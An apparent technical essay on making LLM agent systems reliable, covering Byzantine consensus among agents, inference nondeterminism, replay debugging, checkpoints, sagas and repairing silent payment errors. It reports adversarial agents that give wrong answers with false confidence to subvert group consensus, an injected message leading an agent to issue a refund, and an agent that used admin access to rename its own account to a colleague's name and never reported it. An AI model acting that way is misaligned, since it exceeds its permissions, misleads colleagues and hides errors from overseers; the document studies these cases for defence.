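Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their method found the right answer even though six of seven agents (85.7%) were Byzantine. Classical agreement without signatures tolerates only two faulty participants out of seven.

However, the six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer the questions, not Byzantine agents in the classical sense. In one set-up, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. In one of the networks, 70% of all answers to the maths questions were correct before the agents exchanged any messages. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have answered about 65% of the questions correctly.

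The test was also small, using ten questions from each dataset. The researchers chose these questions because strong models usually got them right and weak models often didn't.

The method relies on confidence scores. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie, so one confident agent can overrule six others.

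When the scores came from asking the models how confident they were, the group's final answer was right on 90 to 100% of the maths questions but only 20 to 40% of the questions from a safety benchmark. When the scores came from a probe trained on the models' activations to predict whether an answer was correct, the final answer was right every time on both.

This suggests that a good probe can pick out the strongest member of a group, at least on these questions. It doesn't show Byzantine fault tolerance, because a Byzantine agent can lie about its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this with adversaries that gave wrong answers and reported a confidence of 1.0.

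Four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem in HMMT-25, a competition maths set. They then exchanged answers with three adversaries. Under Zheng and colleagues' method, the majority of the honest agents ended up right on only 10% of the problems.

The researchers' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores reported confidence. Each agent repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

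1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores their answers itself.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, where F is the number of bad neighbours it has to tolerate.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest.

With this method, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the HMMT-25 problems, up from 10%, but the honest agents had been right on 100% before they communicated. On every problem, four of the seven first answers were correct, so a trusted program that counted them would have made no mistakes. The method is meant for networks that have no such program.

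Discussion did help weaker agents. On MATH-500, a broader set of maths problems, the accuracy of the weak honest agents rose from 42–44% to 55–60%, depending on the network. The strong ones improved from 68% to 71–72%. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 model calls per question, so a company should compare this gain with the gain from spending the same money on a stronger model. The researchers tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of adversary, and they warn that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers.

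*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which all the workers answer at the same time and a separate group of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria. In earlier systems, the group voted on one leader's answer at a time, so a bad leader could force another round, and a mediocre answer could win even when a better one was available.

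The system combines the scores with a geometric median, which limits the effect of extreme values. For a single criterion this is the ordinary median. If four evaluators give an answer 80, 78, 82 and 79 out of 100 and a faulty one gives it 0, the average is 64 but the median is 79. The method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. It can't correct a mistake that most of the evaluators share, because the median then reflects the mistake.

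### When agreement protocols are worth their cost

A company should first ask whether several computers need to hold the same decision without relying on one trusted program. If they don't, the company doesn't need an agreement protocol, even if its models are often wrong.

| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| One trusted program can collect the outputs | An acceptance test or a vote in that program |
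| Several computers must hold the same decision, and they fail only by stopping | A crash-tolerant protocol with 2f + 1 computers |
| Several computers must hold the same decision, and some may lie or equivocate | Byzantine agreement with 3f + 1 computers, run by ordinary code |
| The value itself may be wrong | Independent evidence, or a quorum based on measured values of e and u |

The last row can apply alongside any of the others. If no quorum meets all three of He and Yu's conditions, the company should look for better evidence before adding more models. Model votes are also slow. He and Yu note that ordinary replicas can often commit a decision within milliseconds, while a single model call may take several seconds.

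The invoice reader falls under the first row, because the company owns the payment program and can trust it to collect the outputs. Having ten models vote on each record would take ten model calls, and the models might all misread 1.250 the same way. Matching the record to the purchase order takes no model calls and catches that error.

Byzantine agreement would be worth using if the company, its supplier, the bank and an auditor each kept a copy of a shared ledger and none of them trusted the others, because four participants can tolerate one that lies. They should run it on a single stored record, since separate model calls might give each of them a different amount. The company would still have to check that record against the order before proposing it. Otherwise, all four ledgers could record the same wrong amount, 1.25 euros.

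## Reproducing a fault

Suppose a supplier reports that the company paid 1,250 euros on an invoice although it had already paid a deposit of 300. An engineer runs the same invoice through the reader again and gets the right amount, 950. The fault may still be there, because a language model can return different outputs for the same prompt. In Kraishan's study of tool faults, two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time.

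The output can change for several reasons:

- **Sampling.** The decoder usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at zero the decoder always takes the most probable token.
- **Model version.** The provider may have updated the model since the first run.
- **Tool results.** In an experiment that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Repair or Resample?*, an agent's request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run. When the researchers repeated the run, Wikipedia returned code 429, which means "too many requests".
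- **Rounding.** The model's arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run.

Rounding can change the output even when an engineer sets the temperature to zero, keeps the same model version and supplies the same tool results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this either. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting, according to Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

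### How other people's requests change an answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how rounding changes a model's output. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding them in pairs gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

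The order can change from run to run as follows:

1. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The batch size affects how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up each sum. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of adding four numbers. If the batch contains one request, two parts of the GPU share the work and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both parts have enough to do, so one part adds all four numbers from left to right.
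3. The two orders round differently, which slightly changes the model's scores for the next token.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can reverse their order, and the decoder picks the other one.
5. The model's next input includes that token, so all the text after it may change.

The same request can return a different output because a single user doesn't control what other users send to the server. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. Another common explanation is that the GPU works on many parts of a calculation at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary model serving, because it repeated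 one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

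In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a smaller model. Two runs of a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

A change in wording may be harmless, but the final answer can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the number and type of GPUs. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

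Yuan and colleagues trace these differences to BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Using 32 bits throughout made outputs almost perfectly repeatable but took more memory. As a compromise, they store the model in 16 bits and calculate in 32.

### What deterministic serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26. Improving one kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds.

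vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have deterministic modes. The one in SGLang builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. These modes can be expensive. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415.

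Newer systems have reduced this cost, at least in their developers' own tests:

| System | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size groups and discards everything after a mismatch | Extra cost only for requests that need determinism |
| CoRun | Processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to one fixed size | 15 to 324% more output than with batch-invariant kernels |
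| Detent | Keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones the server uses | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes |

The developers of the DeepSeek-V4 model also report "minimal performance overhead" for their own batch-invariant kernels in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested two configurations of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches when the researchers changed the batch, split the prompt differently or reused stored results. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these tests are stricter than most users need. The paper's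 own system, partly verified by mathematical proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only on the same hardware and software. A company that calls a model over the internet usually controls neither, so it should expect some variation even at temperature zero.

### Bugs that recur and bugs that vanish

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) distinguished two kinds of software bug. "Bohrbugs" are solid, like Bohr's model of the atom, and are easy to find with standard techniques. Retrying the operation triggers them again (Uppal, *CMPSCI 691ST* lecture notes, 2011). "Heisenbugs" vanish when someone looks for them. Gray observed that faults in production software are often transient, which is why restoring a saved state and retrying can work so well.

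A model's mistakes can be of either kind, and its average error rate doesn't show which. Suppose the invoice reader gets 5% of records wrong. It might misread the same 5% of invoices every time, or have a 5% chance of misreading any invoice on each call. After a check rejects a record, a second call never helps in the first case and succeeds 95% of the time in the second. To find out which case applies, the engineer has to run the failed invoice several times.

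Calling the model again is a valid retry if three conditions hold:

- A check has rejected the first output, and will also test the next one.
- The model gets this particular input right in a reasonable share of calls.
- The failed attempt hasn't had any outside effect, such as a payment.

With deterministic serving at temperature zero, retrying an unchanged prompt returns the same rejected record every time, so a Heisenbug (an intermittent fault) becomes a Bohrbug (a repeatable one). The program then has to change something, such as the prompt or the model, before it retries. At a higher temperature, a new seed may be enough.

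Luan and colleagues tested whole-run retries on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all with the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. A complete rerun reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Allowing up to three reruns repaired only 6.90% of the failures, so most reruns that did not reproduce the original failure apparently failed in a different way. Of 54 successful runs, 39 failed at least once when repeated three times.

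A rerun can give the accepted answer without fixing the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted lacked the weather data. A rerun also lacked the data but gave the accepted answer, 30%, and its output stated that it relied on general historical patterns.

### Recording outputs for replicas

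Schneider's replicated services rely on determinism to keep the replicas identical. If each replica called the model itself, the replicas could produce different amounts, and a vote might disconnect a working replica.

As with the payment and ledger programs, the remedy is to store one output, here in the log of requests that every replica processes. A replica catching up after a restart also reads the amount from the log instead of recomputing it. The log is needed even with deterministic serving, because the model or the hardware may have changed since the original call. Shah similarly advises treating the model call as an unpredictable input when debugging and recording its result.

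### Recording and replaying a run

To investigate the deposit error, the engineer needs a log from the original run. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Log every model and tool call in order.** For a model call, store the full input, the model version, the settings and the output. For a tool call, store the arguments and the result.
2. **Replay the run from the log.** The program runs again but receives the recorded outputs instead of making live calls.
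3. **Sample the suspect step repeatedly.** Send the recorded input to the live model many times and count the wrong outputs.

The full input includes the instructions, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the settings the user requested and those the program sent. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) found that logging added only 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded call. But the log will contain bank details, so the company has to remove them or restrict access to the log.

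Step 2 tests the ordinary code. If the logged model output is 950 but the payment record has 1,250, the fault is in the code that ran after the model, and every replay will reproduce it. If the logged output is 1,250, the replay only repeats that output, and the engineer needs step 3 to learn how often the model makes this mistake.

An engineer can also replay most of a run and let one part run live, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. In one of their examples, a user asked for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded request and runs the trading tool live. It fails with the tool's old code and passes once the tool has a limit. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded result, it would give the same result for both versions, because the tool would never run. Chawla and Koul tried the method on six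 small incidents with simulated models, so they haven't shown how well it works on long runs.

A log has no result for a call that the original run didn't make, so a replay needs a rule for what to do if new code leads the agent to search for something else. Luan and colleagues' system compares each request with the log and stops at the first difference, which is safer than returning the wrong recorded result. Replaying each run up to the failing step and then continuing live reproduced 80.78% of the failures, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. Partial replay helped most in long runs, where the log could hold more of the earlier steps constant.

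Repeated sampling can also help find the step that caused a failure. Shah keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, reruns that step and all later ones many times, and measures how often the outcome is still bad. Rerunning an early, irrelevant step can change the outcome, because all the later steps run again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which rerunning still makes a clear difference. For example, if an agent issues a refund because of instructions hidden in a message, the cause may be the step that chose the refund rather than the one that carried it out. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

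### How many runs to make

If a fault makes each run fail independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the same calculation as for demonstrating diagnostic coverage. The table shows how many runs make this chance at least 95%.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

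Seeing a failure once doesn't measure its rate. If 3 of 59 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%.

The same numbers apply to testing a repair. Suppose the reader overlooked the deposit in 5% of runs, and the engineer sees 20 correct runs in a row after changing the prompt. If the change did nothing, this would still happen 36% of the time (0.95^20). After 59 correct runs in a row, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Claiming that it is below 1% takes about 300 correct runs.

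The runs have to vary as ordinary use does. Tests on a quiet server at night may miss a failure that appears only in large batches. With deterministic serving at temperature zero, 300 runs of the same prompt provide no more evidence than one. Running a single invoice 300 times measures the failure rate for that invoice only, so a claim about all invoices needs a random sample of them.

### Reproducible wrong answers

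Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism doesn't require correct output. A deterministic reader that overlooks the deposit on an invoice will overlook it every time. This makes the fault easier to study, but the company still pays 1,250 euros instead of 950.

Determinism also disables checks that rely on variation. If a program takes a vote among three runs of the same deterministic model, the vote is always unanimous. Measures of uncertainty such as semantic entropy are zero for every invoice, whether the output is right or wrong. To use these methods, the company has to allow random sampling and record the seeds so that an engineer can still repeat a run on the same system.

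## Undoing an error found late

A crashed program stops working, so people can usually repair it before much else depends on it. After a silent failure, other steps keep using the wrong value until somebody notices. By then the newest saved copy of the system may contain the error too, and restoring that copy would bring the error back.

A single wrong value can make many later steps wrong. In one 64-step chain of sums from *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an agent got 19 steps wrong because it no longer had a number it needed. Another 26 were wrong only because they used an earlier wrong result.

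Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of the sample, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run and surfaced much later. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the new plan kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. (The AI model Claude traced the errors, and the researchers report no human check of its work.)

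### How long to keep checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rolling back means restoring one. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every I days and finds an error D days after it happened. The newest checkpoint from before the error can be almost D + I days old, so the company has to keep checkpoints for at least that long. With daily checkpoints, a company that finds an error after nine days needs to have kept ten days of checkpoints.

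Nobody knows the detection delay D in advance. It averaged 4.2 days in Paul and Nandy's incidents and reached 60 days in Wu's system. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 4.2 days, 19% of errors would still be undetected after a week and 0.08% after 30 days. Wu's 60-day case suggests that real delays have a longer tail. A company can save storage by keeping daily checkpoints for two weeks and weekly ones for a few months, but restoring a weekly checkpoint can mean redoing up to an extra week of work.

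Rolling back also discards the correct work done since the error. If the company processes 100 invoices a day, going back nine days loses the records of about 900 invoices to fix one. The restored program also has no record of the payments it made during those days, and may make them again. For an error found late, an old checkpoint is often more useful for looking up earlier data than for restoring the whole system.

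### The domino effect and output commit

Rolling back one program can force others to roll back too. Suppose the invoice program and the ledger program exchange messages but save their checkpoints at different times:

1. The invoice program finds an error at 13:00 and returns to its 12:00 checkpoint.
2. It had sent the ledger a message at 12:30. The ledger now holds a message that the invoice program never sent, so it returns to its own 11:00 checkpoint.
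3. The ledger had sent a message at 11:30, which is part of the invoice program's 12:00 checkpoint. The invoice program has to go back further, to 10:00.
4. It had sent a message at 10:30, so the ledger goes back to 9:00.

This can continue until both programs are back at the start. Randell's 1975 paper on recovery blocks called this the domino effect. The usual remedy is to save all the checkpoints together, when no message is in transit. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents. The system waits for current tool calls to finish, blocks new ones, and then saves the agent's files, running programs, and position in the list of calls to outside services.

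Restoring a checkpoint can't undo output that has already left the system, such as a request sent to a bank. The system must therefore ensure, before releasing output, that it will never need to take it back. Engineers call this the output-commit problem. For crashes, it is enough to save the state that led to the output before releasing it, because the program can then rebuild that state. For silent failures, the saved state may itself be wrong, so the program has to wait for a check on the content before releasing the output.

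*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Sagas and compensating actions

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, a way to recover without restoring old state. A saga splits a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step has a compensating action, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, that offsets its effect. If T₄ fails, the program runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to language models.

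A program arranging a trip might book a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train booking fails, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. This rarely restores the starting point exactly, because the airline may keep a fee and someone may already have acted on the booking.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because a later step may need something that an earlier one created. If a program creates a supplier file and then books a payment to that supplier, it has to reverse the booking before it deletes the file.

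A saga normally starts compensating when a step reports a failure. In a silent failure, every step reports success, so the saga finishes without compensating. The company can still run the compensating actions nine days later if it has kept the details they need, such as the bank's payment reference.

### The procedure

The company has to complete the first three steps before anything goes wrong:

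1. Sort the agent's actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones.
2. Delay the irreversible actions, or have a person approve them.
3. Record which earlier outputs each step used.
4. When someone finds an error, stop new steps from using it and trace everything that depended on it.
5. Compensate for the affected steps, starting with the latest.
6. Correct the agent's memory as well as the environment, then redo the work that is still needed.

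| Kind of action | Example | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a draft record | Save the old version |
| Compensable | Paying a supplier | Keep the payment reference and the details for a refund request |
| Irreversible | Emailing confidential prices | Delay it, or ask a person |

Preparation can make an action easier to undo. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deleting an email, which is reversible if the program makes a copy first. When no undo is possible, *GoEX* limits the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it read email but not send any.

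A delay helps only if somebody could discover the error in the meantime. If a supplier notices an overpayment only when the money arrives, holding the payment for a week achieves nothing. The company could instead tell the supplier the amount a week before paying, so the supplier can object while the payment is still easy to cancel.

For the third step, *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be bad, these links give a limited list of effects to examine.

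### A wrong payment found after nine days

Take the overlooked deposit again, with Nordwind as the supplier that gets 1,250 euros instead of 950. The agent also saves a note for later invoices: "Nordwind: pay the full total." Nordwind reports the overpayment nine days later. The company's records show these steps (all fictional):

| Day | Step | What it used | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pays 1,250 euros and books it in the ledger | The wrong record | Ask for 300 back and correct the ledger |
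| 0 | Saves the note | The wrong record | Delete the note |
| 4 | Pays 2,000 euros on a second invoice, overlooking a deposit of 500, and books it | The note | Ask for 500 back and correct the ledger |
| 6 | Pays 400 euros on an invoice with no deposit | The note | None, because the amount is right |
| 7 | Emails a cost report to the managers | The ledger | Send a correction |

The company first blocks the note and holds all other payments to Nordwind. It then works through the table from bottom to top, telling the managers the report is wrong before it corrects the two payments. Afterwards it rereads both invoices, compares the amounts with its own record of deposits and sends a new report.

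Restoring the whole database to day 0 would have removed the note and the ledger entries but not recovered the 800 euros. Nordwind might prefer to deduct the money from its next invoice, in which case a person has to change the plan. If a manager has already cut a budget because of the report, that decision also depends on the error, but no log contains the decision.

### Cleaning the agent's memory

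Deleting a wrong memory may not be enough. *StateWise* (2026) found that removal reduced the harm but left agents without information they needed for the task. So the company may have to replace its note with a correct one, such as "Nordwind: subtract deposits."

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the tracing in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their program records which memories, tool results and earlier claims each step cited, then follows these links from the faulty memory to find the affected steps, rather than treating every later step as affected. It keeps a step that also has support from an unaffected source. It deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the final answer.

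The test used 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all with GPT-4o. The table includes a version that reran most of the original steps.

| Repair | Correct answer afterwards | Repaired cases that failed again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
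| Trace the links, rerun most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

The selective repair gave the most correct answers, but over a quarter of those cases failed again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory. For payments, a repair that lasts seems worth 24 model calls. But rerunning a step that pays someone is safe only if the program can undo the payment or prevent a duplicate.

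The results are also optimistic because the researchers told every method which memories were faulty. The rule for keeping steps is lenient too. It keeps a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget even if one good source supports only the destination. For the 400-euro payment on day 6, the company should check the amount itself.

The model's context also needs correcting after a rollback, since it may still describe actions that were undone. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), Guo and colleagues keep the old text, which may help the agent avoid repeating a failed attempt, and add a description of the restored state.

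### Why the classical methods break for agents

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a paper from Meta, explain why four standard recovery methods don't carry over to agents:

| Method | How it works | Why agents break it |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | A database records each change before making it, and finishes or undoes incomplete changes after a crash | An agent may run arbitrary code, which has no standard undo |
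| Replication | Each replica runs the same commands on its own full copy of the data | Agents act on outside systems, and their outputs vary |
| Checkpoints | The program restores a saved state and repeats the later work | Nobody can save the whole outside environment, and repeating the work may give a different result |
| Durable workflow | The system records the result of each unpredictable step and reuses it after a crash | Developers must define the steps and compensating actions in advance, but the model chooses them as it goes |

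LogAct keeps the first idea, recording an action before running it, and has a model work out the repair. The authors call this semantic recovery:

1. The agent writes each intended action to a shared log that survives crashes, then runs it and logs the result.
2. If the part that runs the actions crashes, it writes a special entry to the log when it restarts.
3. The model reads the log and proposes code to inspect the environment and find out how far the interrupted action got.
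4. The model then proposes actions that either finish the job or undo it.

In the recovery test, an agent was calculating checksums for 2,000 folders when it exceeded a three-minute time limit. A second agent's prompt told it to avoid repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of the slowdown. It read the log and found that 1,184 folders were done. It noticed that the first agent's code listed files very slowly, rewrote the code and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

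This result is useful for crashes and timeouts, but the experiment covered only a single loud failure. The agent only had to continue the job, so the experiment didn't test undoing anything. Balakrishnan and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that semantic recovery leaves the system in a clean state, because a model's output is hard to test.

An error found late is harder to handle than a crash. LogAct allows only one action in progress at a time, so a crash leaves only that action in doubt. After a silent failure, every action since the error may need examining. The log would help the company trace those actions, but somebody still has to discover the wrong amount.

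### What agent undo systems can restore

STRATUS, a 2025 system in which agents repair cloud services, treats each repair as a transaction. As *POLAR* (2026) describes it, an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system keeps or reverses each transaction depending on a measure of the problem's severity. This should catch a repair that increases the measured severity, but a harmful change that doesn't affect the measure would stay in place.

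For outside services, Planarian instead uses ordinary code to undo changes. Before a database change, the code saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records the identifiers of the changed rows. It can then restore the old rows and delete any new ones. If it can't determine how to reverse a request, it rejects the request before running it.

| System | What it can undo | How its developers tested it |
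|---|---|---|
| GoEX (2024) | Actions on files, databases and services where the program has enough access | Open-source prototype |
| SagaLLM (2025) | Steps that have a compensating action | Four planning problems, including a family dinner and a wedding |
| STRATUS (2025) | Recorded steps of a cloud repair | Cloud repair tasks |
| LogAct (2026) | In principle, whatever the model can work out how to reverse | One interrupted checksum task, with no undo |
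| Planarian (2026) | Local files, running programs and SQL database changes | Recorded runs of administration, software and database tasks, followed by rollbacks |

The tests for SagaLLM mostly check whether a revised plan still satisfies its constraints. When a flight in the dinner problem was three hours late, Claude 3.7 made a new schedule that left the oven unattended. SagaLLM handles this by returning everyone to the last saved state and planning again with all the constraints, but changing a schedule is much easier than getting money back. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds that SagaLLM can't recover agents that run fixed code or that combine fixed code with prompts.

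Planarian provides the most direct evidence of undoing real changes, and it added only 1 to 3% to the time taken to complete administration and database tasks. But its prototype reverses changes in only one kind of outside service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds rather than systems in daily use.

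### The account that nobody renamed back

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a harmful agent action in a simulated software company, documented in a complete public log. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with the account still under the wrong name.

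Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's state wouldn't have changed the name back, because the name was stored in the shared chat system. An administrator could have looked up the old name and restored it in seconds. The only possible repair for the misdirected message was to send a correction. Both repairs required someone to notice the rename, which the agent never reported as a problem.

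### When the compensating action is wrong

A model can also make a silent error while repairing an earlier one. Suppose it asks Nordwind to refund 30 euros instead of 300. Nordwind pays, the log records a successful compensation, and the company has still lost 270 euros. The nine-day example needs five compensating actions: two refund requests, two ledger corrections and an email. If each has an independent 5% chance of a silent error, the chance of at least one is about 23%.

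Ordinary code should therefore do as much of the repair as possible. Once the right amount is known, a program can subtract 950 from 1,250 and fill in the refund request. The model may still have to choose which actions to take, but engineers can limit its options. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents that repair online services can use only seven kinds of action, and a separate program checks each plan before it runs. This limits the damage but doesn't ensure a correct repair, because a refund request for 30 euros instead of 300 would still be a permitted kind of action.

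*POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the original action is taken, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. This also reveals which actions have no possible recovery.

After the repair, the company needs to run an acceptance test on the result as well as log each compensating action. It paid Nordwind 3,650 euros on the three invoices but owed 2,850. Once the refunds arrive, payments minus refunds must equal 2,850. With refunds of 30 and 500 euros, the difference is 3,120, and the test fails. The figure of 2,850 should come from the company's own record of deposits, because a figure from the model might omit the same deposit again.

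A correct compensating action can also do harm if the data has changed since the error. Planarian restores saved database rows on the assumption that nobody else has changed them. Over nine days, a clerk might have updated Nordwind's address in the same row, and restoring the old row would erase that update. The repair should change only the wrong field, and only if that field still contains the value the error left there. If it contains a different value, a person should decide what to do.
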